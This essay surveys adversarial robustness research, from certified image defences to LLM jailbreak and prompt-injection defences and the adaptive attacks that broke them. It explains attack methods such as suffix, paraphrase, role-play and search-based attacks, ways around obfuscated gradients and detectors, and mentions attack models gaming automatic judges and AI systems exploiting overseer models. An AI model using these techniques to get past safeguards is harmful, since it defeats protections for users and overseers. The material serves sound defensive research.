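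If the attacker may move each input by up to 0.2, u can fall to 0.6 and v can rise to 0.7. The interval method then gives a lower bound of −0.1 for u − v, and the proof fails. But u − v equals b, which never falls below 0.3, so no attack exists. The bound is too low because the method treats u and v as independent, although both contain a. In a deep network, this loss of precision builds up from layer to layer.

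Wong and Kolter kept more of these connections. The set of outputs an attacker can reach has an irregular shape, so they enclosed it in a larger convex one, meaning a shape without dents, whose worst point is much easier to bound. If the worst point in the larger shape gives the right label, so does every output the attacker can reach. The method sometimes fails to certify a safe picture, but it never certifies an unsafe one. They computed the bound with one backward pass through a slightly modified network, which took little enough computation to use in training. Training then lowers a proven upper limit on the loss, whereas PGD training lowers the loss under the best attack found so far.

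On handwritten digits, their classifier provably made errors on less than 5.8% of test pictures under any attack within a bound of 0.1 per pixel. But digits are an easy case. Two years later, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no method of this type had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in a thousand categories.

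### Proof by adding noise

Cohen and colleagues avoided analysing the network at all. In randomized smoothing, the software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Others had proposed this and proved weaker guarantees. Cohen and colleagues found the largest guarantee possible from the label probabilities alone:

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

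Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B is the same for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28. If p_A is 0.9, p_B is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, and no change smaller than that can alter the label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, whereas the usual limit applies to each pixel separately.

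The proof works because changing the picture only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, and the network gives a noisy picture the same label whichever cloud it came from. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible network for the defender has a flat boundary between two labels, at right angles to the attacker's change. For that network, a change of size 0.3 lowers the probability of the correct label from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the two labels tie.

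The proof doesn't depend on the network's design, so it applies to networks of any size. But the software has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Sampling takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network per picture.

A radius of 0.64, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, allows each value to change by just under 3/255, well below the usual 8/255. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the guarantee weakens quickly as the radius grows.

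| Radius | Certified accuracy | Same classifier on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. *CEAR* (2026) reports the same trade-off in newer methods.

Certified results since 2019 are hard to rank because they use different radii and different ways of measuring a change. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports one of the highest recent certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, 84.3%, against 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The guarantee covers changes that sum to at most 0.5, or about 127 brightness steps shared among 3,072 values. The figure also depends on how well a linear approximation of the network estimates the effect of noise. It is still about ten points below the 94.78% that the undefended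 network on the RobustBench list gets on ordinary pictures, and the best undefended classifiers get 99.5%.

Certification therefore worked for images, but only for small changes and with major drawbacks. Two of its developers soon worked on chat models. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote both of these image papers, also co-developed the GCG attack, and Eric Wong co-developed one of the first defences against it.

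### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) bases its proof on the attacker only adding tokens, which the defender can remove. A proof about added text can't rely on the change being small, because a suffix may be longer than the request it follows.

Their method, erase-and-check, needs a safety filter that labels a text as harmful or safe. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot must not reveal a recipe, and its filter flags "Give me the secret sauce recipe". An attacker finds that the filter labels the request safe when "violin harbour nine" is added to the end. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole message, then removes "nine", "harbour" and "violin" in turn, running the filter again after each removal. The last removal restores the original request, which the filter flags. The system blocks a message if the filter flags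 any version of it.

To cover suffixes of up to d tokens, the filter has to run d + 1 times, or 21 times for a standard 20-token GCG suffix. One of the shortened versions it checks always equals the bare request, whichever tokens the attacker added and however they found them. The 21 checks therefore cover all 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

Kumar and colleagues state the guarantee as an inequality:

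share of attacked requests blocked ≥ share of bare requests the filter flags

They could therefore calculate the certified rate without running any attacks. The rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests with Llama 2 instructed to act as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. The defence protects better than the filter alone, since GCG got every harmful request past the DistilBERT filter alone with only 12 added tokens.

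But if the filter misses a harmful request with nothing added to it, erase-and-check guarantees nothing for any version of that request. A filter that flagged every message would have a perfect guarantee but be useless, so Kumar and colleagues also tested harmless prompts. Erase-and-check let through at least 97% of them with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT.

Each additional check can raise a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts at random, 21 independent checks would block 19% of harmless messages. The actual share was much smaller, because the shortened versions of one message resemble each other and the researchers trained DistilBERT on shortened prompts. Erase-and-check also can't take a harmless ending into account. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a harmful request followed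 by an instruction to refuse it and explain the danger, which the method would also block.

Kumar and colleagues extended the proof to a block of tokens inserted anywhere and to single tokens scattered through the request, but the number of checks rises steeply in these cases. For scattered tokens, checking a prompt with DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds when the limit was two added tokens and 28 seconds when it was six. They also tried faster versions that check only some of the shortened texts, but these have no guarantee.

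Kumar and colleagues wanted a proof because stronger attacks had broken the image defences they cite, but their proof draws little on the image work. Their guarantees were much better than those from randomized smoothing because they used the fact that attackers want harmful requests to look safe, while hardly anyone wants a safe request to look harmful. The defender therefore only needs a guarantee against harmful requests passing as safe.

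### SmoothLLM and its assumption

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) stayed closer to the image method in *SmoothLLM*. They had found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters a percentage of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A judge decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

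With more than six copies and random character swaps, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna, where it had been 98%, and Llama 2, where it had been about 51%. The defence needs no retraining and runs the model far fewer times than image smoothing does. But it made the models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters altered.

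The proof requires the attack to be "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k characters of the suffix change and succeeds if fewer do. We can then calculate the chance that a random copy breaks the attack, and from that the chance that the vote blocks it. Voting makes the more likely result even more likely. If each copy has an 80% chance of breaking the attack, a vote over ten copies blocks it about 99.4% of the time, counting a tie as a win for the defender. If each copy has only a 40% chance, the vote blocks the attack about 37% of the time.

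This guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. Cohen and colleagues' proof covers every change within the radius, including those designed with full knowledge of the defence, whereas Robey and colleagues' proof covers only fragile attacks, and an attacker can look for one that isn't fragile. They call fragility a simplifying assumption and support it with measurements on GCG suffixes.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) criticises the assumption as too strict and replaces it with one that allows a small fraction of altered copies to keep working as jailbreaks. The new assumption describes real suffixes better, but it is still an assumption about the attack.

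Robey and colleagues also attacked SmoothLLM themselves, but suffixes built against a version that gradients could pass through did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. Chen and colleagues later tried a stronger search on three open models defended by SmoothLLM. The models still refused 62% to 68% of 50 harmful requests, compared with none when undefended. Chen and colleagues think these figures overstate the defence's strength, because random changes can make jailbreaks harder to find without removing them. They also identified refusals by looking for stock phrases.

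### How many tokens a proof can cover

Chen and colleagues then calculated guarantees that require no assumption about fragility. They smoothed a detector, a language model instructed to decide whether a prompt is harmful. The smoothed detector makes many copies of a prompt, randomly alters tokens in each, and flags the prompt if the original detector flags a large enough share of the copies.

In the simplest version, it hides each token with probability β. If an attacker has replaced d tokens, a copy of the attacked prompt can match a copy of the original only when all d are hidden, which happens with probability βᵈ. In the worst case, the detector misses every other copy, so:

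share of attacked copies flagged ≥ p − (1 − βᵈ)

where p is the share it flags for the original prompt. Suppose β is 10% and the detector flags 99.9% of the original's copies. For two replaced tokens, the guaranteed share is 99.9% − 99%, or 0.9%. For three, it is 99.9% − 99.9%, which is zero.

The guaranteed share is so small that the threshold for flagging a prompt must also be tiny. Chen and colleagues set it at 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000, and used a million copies per prompt to estimate p. They chose the threshold by checking it against harmless prompts, but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. In six representative settings, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average certified size to zero.

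With GPT-4o as the detector and a version that replaces tokens at random, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens on 50 harmful requests. With random changes to characters, as in SmoothLLM, it covered 3.84 characters. These numbers are small partly because a few changes can remove the meaning of a short request. Replacing one word turns "How do I rob a bank?" into "How do I find a bank?", which a detector should not flag. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that a perfect detector could tolerate only about 2.12 replaced tokens on average before some change removed the harmful meaning. The token guarantee was therefore already close to the best possible on these requests. Its weakness is that the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how different two requests are.

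They also certified an average of 6.41 replaced tokens with Llama 3 8B in a setting meant to resemble suffix attacks. The software kept the first ten tokens fixed, added padding at the end and smoothed everything after the fixed tokens. The average covers only replacements within the smoothed region, so it doesn't mean that the detector resists any suffix of six tokens. A GCG suffix that filled 20 positions of the padding would far exceed the certified average. None of these guarantees covers inserted or deleted tokens, or the complete system that a company would deploy.

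New certificates continued to appear in 2026. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly remove tokens from the part of the input an attacker controls, keep the rest fixed, and train Llama 3 to cope with the gaps. They report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this was measured against particular attacks, and the proof covers only a limited number of changed tokens. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a smoothing defence that works with any model, including closed ones, and reports good results against adaptive attacks. Neither result guarantees protection against rewritten requests.

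### A paraphrase and a role-play request

An attacker could instead ask the restaurant chatbot, "What goes into the special dressing, and how much of each?" No number of deletions turns this into "Give me the secret sauce recipe", so the erase-and-check guarantee for the original request doesn't apply. The theorem would hold for the paraphrase as a new bare request only if the filter already flags it. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

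The paraphrase also differs from the original in nearly every token and in length, so it is outside Chen and colleagues' bounds. SmoothLLM's assumption fails as well, because a model can usually still understand an ordinary question with a few misspelled letters. Robey and colleagues' results against PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewords a request until another complies, are consistent with this. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence therefore helped against some rewording, although there was no proof that it would.

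Role-play is slightly different because the attacker may leave the forbidden request intact and put a long story in front of it. Erase-and-check could in principle cover this by deleting every possible block of text, but with a 300-token story and a ten-token request, the filter would run about 48,000 times. A harmless message of the same length would go through as many checks, and a single false alarm would block it. If the attacker weaves the request into the story, so that a retired chef teaches his granddaughter the sauce, there may be no bare request for the filter to find.

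The proofs are correct, but they best cover attacks that add strings of tokens, which skilled attackers seldom need. The researchers who developed the proofs knew this. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring differences in meaning, but there is no agreed way to do that, for the same reason that jailbreaks have no natural bound. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audits defences that screen or alter the input, using attacks that work through meaning.

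### Guarantees from permissions

For AI agents, some researchers base the guarantee on the software around the model instead of the model itself. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues did this for prompt injection, with agents whose permissions limit what injected text can make them do. If an agent has permission to read a user's email but not to send any, a malicious email can't make it forward the inbox, even if the model is completely fooled. The guarantee depends on ordinary software enforcing the permission correctly. Nobody has to prove anything about the neural network or list the texts an attacker might write, so this approach avoids the problem that defeated the proofs about prompts. Its methods come from computer security, where limiting a program's permissions is much older than the study of adversarial images. The image work contributed at most a good reason to assume that the model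 will be fooled. The approach doesn't help against someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get forbidden information, because the harm is in the answer itself and a chatbot needs permission to answer.

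## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Most jailbreak defences have no proof that they work, so the main evidence for them is that attacks on them failed. That evidence is weak if the attacks are older than the defence, because they may not suit it. Image researchers needed several years and many public failures to accept that only adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, test it well.

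### Ten detectors

By 2017, many image researchers had switched from trying to label altered pictures correctly to trying to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know about the detector, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew how its designers had trained it but had to build a copy.

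One detector was a digit classifier retrained with an extra label, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained classifier, treating "adversarial" as one more label to avoid. The attack succeeded every time and had to change the digits only about 10% more than before. Another detector was a separate network, so they merged its score with the classifier's scores and attacked the combination, again succeeding every time.

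Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as digits. The results depended heavily on the attacker's loss function. The most obvious choice often made a detector look much stronger than it was, which would mislead a designer who tried only that one.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

Designers began to test their defences with strong attacks such as PGD, and some defences seemed to survive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the network just as easy to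 fool.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before it reaches the network. A value of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and still does if the attacker changes it very slightly. The slope of the loss is therefore zero, so PGD never moves and the classifier looks robust. But the attacker can compute the slope as if the rounding weren't there and learn that raising this value raises the loss. Adding the usual 8/255 takes it to about 0.551, which rounds to 0.6, so the network receives a change about three times as large as the one the attacker made. If the values are evenly spread, about 31% of them will jump by a full tenth and the rest won't change, so the average change is the same as without the defence.

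Athalye and colleagues attacked defences whose gradients were missing or wrong. They ran the defence unchanged on the picture, but replaced the part that caused the problem with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Other defences altered the picture at random, so each gradient described a different version of it. For these, they averaged the gradient over many random versions. A third type of defence used long chains of computation in which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. They avoided computing gradients through the chain by rewriting the problem in other variables.

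"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reported attacks that broke six of the seven defences relying on obfuscated gradients completely and the seventh partly. Without any added adversarial training, the six classified between 0% and 9% of the attacked pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, still classified 47% correctly.

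The paper also lists signs that a gradient attack isn't working properly:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attacker who can't see the gradient does better than one who can.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search missed.
- An attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails.
- A larger limit on the change doesn't make the attack more successful.

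### Guidelines, and thirteen more failures

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and seven colleagues including Goodfellow and Mądry, then explained how to test a defence. They wanted every defence paper to state a threat model, because nobody can disprove a claim of robustness that doesn't specify the attacker. They also told designers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a secret that is easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each picture. Computer security has long worked on this assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle.

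After building a defence, the designer should try as hard as possible to break it. Carlini and colleagues write in the guidelines that a test without adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility". They argue that even people with no interest in hackers should care about such attacks. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker who searches for failures may find one quickly.

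Designers quickly took up the advice to test their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. They also picked thirteen recent defences from the main conferences and got past all of them, although nearly all of those papers had included an adaptive attack.

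Some of the original tests had failed because designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to theirs. Others had used a loss that could rise without the classifier making a mistake, so even maximising it perfectly might not have produced one. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers and used only well-known tools. The designers of all but one defence replied and agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

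Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. Their AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs two versions of PGD and two other attacks with the same settings on every classifier, so designers can't weaken the test by choosing bad settings, deliberately or accidentally. A classifier gets credit for a picture only if it withstands all four attacks. In their tests, some attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one of the four worked well on each.

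AutoAttack made possible a public ranking, RobustBench, which covered more than 120 defended models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack score next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The second figure matters because a designer can, even unintentionally, build a defence that stops AutoAttack's four attacks but not others. Croce and Hein themselves see AutoAttack as a complement to adaptive attacks.

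### One minus sign

Even with guidelines, a standard attack and a public ranking, researchers published bad tests. In his talk to alignment researchers, Carlini showed a defence from one of the top computer-security conferences. The classifier got 92% of ordinary pictures right. Under the designers' own attack, which was meant to lower accuracy, it got 100% right on a sample. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient raised accuracy, going the other way should lower it. He changed one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

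He didn't name the defence, but it is very probably Sabre, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted for 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes the same break. Sabre cleans up a picture before passing it to an adversarially trained network, and its designers claimed it was three times as robust as the best earlier defence.

Carlini first removed one line that replaced the gradient of the cleaning step with a poor estimate, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then revised the code three times, and he broke each revision by changing a single line. One revision rounded the pixel values with a function whose slope pointed away from the successful attacks almost everywhere. For the last revision, he put a minus sign in front of PGD's step size, and accuracy fell to 4%, worse than guessing among ten labels.

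The problems were visible in the Sabre paper. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 guidelines and a screenshot from the paper, and asked it for one thing that suggested a flawed test. It picked out a claim of about 93% accuracy at a perturbation bound of 0.5. At that bound an attacker can turn every picture the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. When Carlini asked about another part, GPT-4 pointed out that accuracy on a set of speech recordings rose from about 84% to about 96% under attack.

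Sabre's designers hadn't tested it against an adaptive attack, and they told Carlini that they had meant it to resist only the attacks in their paper. So seven years after the ten detectors, expert reviewers still accepted a defence without that test. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this history as a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them.

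### The warning of 2023

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) warned that research on chat models was about to repeat this cycle. They blamed part of the image field's trouble on its slowness to adopt good testing practice, and wanted language-model researchers to adopt some from the start. They thought a paper should state whether the model has a protective system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which part of the input the attacker may change and by how many tokens, and whether the attacker wants one exact answer or any harmful one. It should also say whether the attacker can use images or change the embeddings directly.

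Schwinn and colleagues illustrated the danger with erase-and-check, a defence that removes tokens from the end of a message and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. Its guarantee assumes that the filter can find a harmful request in the message. They replaced the harmful words in a request with vague ones, then searched for a suffix that made the model begin the original harmful answer. The filter flagged neither the vague request nor the suffix. This took them much less than a day, though they tried it on only one example and didn't claim a full evaluation.

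Whether this broke the defence depends on which rule we apply. The proof still holds, because it covers only tokens added to a request that the filter flags. The 2019 guidelines say that an attack outside the stated threat model is useful to know about but doesn't break the defence, so by that standard erase-and-check was not broken. Schwinn and colleagues argue that threat models should be as loose as possible, since a defence with a narrow one will probably fail once the attacker ignores its limits. For image classifiers, the guidelines' rule stopped attackers from cheating by making large changes to the image. Real users of a chat model have no such limits, so a defence can count as unbroken under the same rule and still be useless in practice. In this case, good practice from image research had to change before it could help with language models.

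### Benchmarks for jailbreaks

The language-model field soon had its own counterparts to RobustBench. *HarmBench*, the 2024 benchmark that introduced R2D2, has a fixed list of 510 harmful behaviours, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026). JailbreakBench, also from 2024, has 100 harmful requests and a matching set of harmless ones, which lets researchers check whether a defence also blocks ordinary users. Groups that use the same list at least measure attack success rates on the same requests.

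RobustBench could rank image classifiers because AutoAttack searches for new altered pictures to fool each one. Jailbreak benchmarks can specify the requests and the judge, but no text attack is reliable enough to fill the same role. Designers can instead use an easier test, collecting jailbreak prompts that worked on older models and counting how many still work. Schwinn and colleagues had supported simple, narrow benchmarks while attacks were weak, but warned that researchers might overfit to them.

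### Twelve defences in 2025

By October 2025 Nasr and colleagues thought designers had ignored the warning. They wrote that most designers tested their defences on fixed sets of old prompts, or ran a general attack such as GCG with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. They took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each.

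Their attacks came from four families:

- Gradient attacks, a version of GCG, which they used on one defence only.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes prompts and learns from the scores they get.
- Evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts.
- People, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

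The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences. Only two of them were meant to stop jailbreaks. A gradient attack and reinforcement learning each defeated the protective prompt, and reinforcement learning succeeded every time against circuit breakers. The other ten were meant to stop prompt injection, so the study shows more about prompt injection than about people who jailbreak a chatbot for their own use.

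The clearest comparison comes from tests on a simulated office assistant that reads emails and other material containing planted instructions. The table gives the success rates of one fixed attack template and of the evolutionary search, which had up to 800 tries per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
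| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Marking the text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request at the end | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Filter: PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Filter: Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Filter: PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Second run to check the first (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a useless defence tested with it on that model would have earned a perfect score. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON, but the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and 89% against MELON.

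In the search results, three defences still cut the attacks' success rate on GPT-5 Mini by a quarter or more. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget would have closed the gap, but they didn't test this. Some of the protection also made the assistant much worse at ordinary tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 74% of them without a defence and 39% with PIGuard.

The search program and the human participants both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence, all involving prompt injection. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours people somewhat, because it counts a success if any participant managed it, but gives the program only a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Still, the best participants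 often needed far fewer attempts than the program.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the testing of language-model defences was "strictly worse" than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. This is hard to believe if it means that a smaller share of defences were tested well. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, almost no image defence was tested against an adaptive attack in 2017, and Nasr and colleagues picked their 12 defences for variety, so we can't use their sample to estimate how common good testing was in 2025. The claim makes more sense if it means that designers in 2025 had less excuse for poor testing, because they had guidelines and a long list of broken defences to learn from, which image researchers lacked in 2015.

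### Why the practice is harder to follow

The failure to test language-model defences against adaptive attackers is partly excusable, because such testing takes much more work for a chat model than for an image classifier. Carlini said in his talk that he could tell within two days whether an image defence works, but that he didn't think anyone could do this for a language-model defence. He was answering a question about whether text might be easier to defend than images, since it has far fewer possible inputs. He agreed that it might be, but worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had succeeded.

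An image researcher who suspects a defence of hiding its gradients can repair the gradient, run PGD again and expect a clear answer. Gradient searches on text are less reliable. Carlini and others found in 2023, using a brute-force check, that these searches often miss inputs known to work. A failed search on a defended chat model is therefore weak evidence that the defence works, even if the designer ran the search honestly.

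This also makes some of the warning signs from 2018 unreliable. If an attacker without the gradient beats an attacker who has it, an image researcher should suspect that the defence is obfuscating its gradients. With chat models this happens all the time, whether or not there is a defence, so a designer can't use it to detect obfuscated gradients.

The other difficulty is scoring, because attack programs learn to exploit the mistakes of automatic judges. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which earned a high score without showing any weakness in the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases, which a small team may not have time to do.

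A judge's mistakes can change results even when no attacker exploits them. Niloy and Rahaman first scored answers with a program that looked for stock refusal phrases. It found that 41% of their prompts succeeded against Llama 3.1 and 17% against the older Llama 3. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figures were 18% and 17%. The program recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 80 refusals with curly ones as successful attacks, 49 of them from Llama 3.1.

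Nasr and colleagues don't think automated attacks can find every weakness, so they advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand and to release it in a form that others can easily attack. Neither step takes much computing power, so a small team has little reason to skip either.

### Has adaptive testing become normal?

Derya and Sunar (2026) treat adaptive testing as a requirement for credible claims about language-model safety. They studied JBShield, a detector that reads the model's hidden states for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. The JBShield paper reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings, including against attacks modified to weaken the harmful signal while strengthening the jailbreak signal. Because the detector needs both signals, Derya and Sunar built a version of the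 GCG attack that only pushed the harmful signal below its threshold. Its average success rate on Llama 3 8B was 46%. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem in 2020, when designers had tested their defences with adaptive attacks that were too weak.

They then proposed their own detector and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is a better test than most defences get. But they restricted the study to GCG suffixes, so the results don't cover role-play or other jailbreaks in plain language. Also, nobody outside the team had yet tried to break the detector.

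Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, also adapted their attacks to the defences. They tested seven safeguards for open chat models and adapted the attack to all but one, reporting that the last would have taken too much computation. A search that assembles readable sentences succeeded on 74% of harmful requests with no safeguard and 3% with a safeguard classifier. When they switched to a language model that rewrites its own prompts, with a thirtieth of the search budget, the rate against the classifier rose to 19%. Testing with only the first attack would have overstated the classifier's protection.

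Another of their safeguards used the model's hidden states to detect harmful prompts. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the attacked prompts. Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2017 that attackers could also bypass detectors built to protect image classifiers.

The older habit of testing defences against fixed attacks also persists. Niloy and Rahaman tested four simple defences on the same 20 prompts per model, without adapting the prompts to each defence. A system prompt reminding the model to refuse harmful requests cut successful attacks from 10 to 2 on one model and from 9 to 1 on another. They rightly call these results provisional, because they scored them with the program that misread apostrophes. Nasr and colleagues had already broken similar prompting defences.

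Other defence papers from 2026 also vary in how they test. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* reports tests against adaptive attacks, while Cheng and colleagues measured their certified defence against particular gradient attacks. These papers are too few to calculate a share like the one Tramèr and colleagues found for images, so it is too early to call adaptive testing the norm, though some designers now do it without being told to.

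### Who learned the lesson

Much of the evidence in both fields comes from a small group. Carlini co-wrote the 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2025 papers on broken defences, as well as the Sabre paper. Tramèr co-wrote the 2020 and 2025 papers. Schwinn gave the warning in 2023 and re-tested circuit breakers in 2024. If designers had routinely tested their defences against adaptive attacks, this group wouldn't have had so many near-zero attack success rates to overturn.

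But skill at adaptive testing spread beyond the circles around Carlini and Schwinn. Within two months of the GCG paper, Jain and colleagues tested the perplexity filter against an attacker with full knowledge of it. Derya, Sunar, Alotaibi and Ahmed, who belong to neither circle, cite the older work on image classifiers as their reason for testing this way. In that field, it took about three years before most designers of defences tried adaptive attacks at all, and in 2020 most of those attempts were still too weak.

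Image research therefore passed on the ability to break defences much more successfully than the habit of trying to break them before publishing. That ability shortens the time that people believe a false claim. Circuit breakers and the re-test that broke them both appeared in 2024, and outside researchers first attacked erase-and-check within months. But this protects people only when a skilled attacker takes an interest in a defence, and designers publish far more defences than the limited number of skilled attackers can examine.

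## What safeguard designers did with the lesson that robustness is hard

At the end of the introduction to their 2023 paper on the GCG attack, Zou and colleagues asked, if attacks on chat models followed the same pattern as attacks on vision systems, what that would mean for the whole approach of training a model to refuse. They were pessimistic, noting that hardly anyone used the best defences for image classifiers, because these took too much computing power, made the classifier worse on ordinary pictures, and usually stopped only one narrowly defined kind of attack. They thought this history was a reason to look for "rigorous wholesale alternatives" to repairing a model that can already produce harmful content.

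FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, had raised a related worry a few months earlier in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for aligning AI use a helper model to train or check the main one, and the main model might learn to exploit the helper's weaknesses. FAR.AI's researchers rated the popular plans by how able and how motivated the main model would be to exploit the helper. They found at least some risk in every plan and a high risk in many, though they called the ratings subjective. A safeguard classifier has a similar weakness, because it is also a neural network and users can search for inputs that fool it.

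Carlini stated the lesson most fully at the *Vienna Alignment Workshop* in July 2024, in the talk on what alignment researchers could learn from his field. He told them not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial example problem, meaning one that they could solve only by also solving adversarial examples. Guaranteeing that a chatbot will never explain how to build a bomb, whatever anyone types, would require solving adversarial examples, while ensuring that most people need a long time to get the explanation would not.

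As in the 2019 guidelines, Nicholas Carlini argued for testing against attackers even where nobody expects any, because a model that nobody can trick into deceiving its user is very unlikely to do so by accident. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* he also suspected that image researchers had made their own problem too hard. They had assumed an attacker who has the whole model and can do anything with it, and progress on defences had nearly stopped after 2020. He said there were many ways to choose an easier problem but didn't list them.

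### An easier problem

A company that runs a chat model on its own servers faces a weaker attacker than the one Carlini described. In image-classifier research, the attacker can try a million altered pictures on his own computer without anyone noticing. Someone attacking a hosted chat model can only send inputs and read the answers, and the company can record every attempt.

Anthropic's safeguards team made the problem easier still in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) by trying to stop only universal jailbreaks, and only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that one lucky answer would help an untrained person very little, because making such a weapon requires detailed answers to nearly every question along the way, and an untrained person can't tell whether an answer is right.

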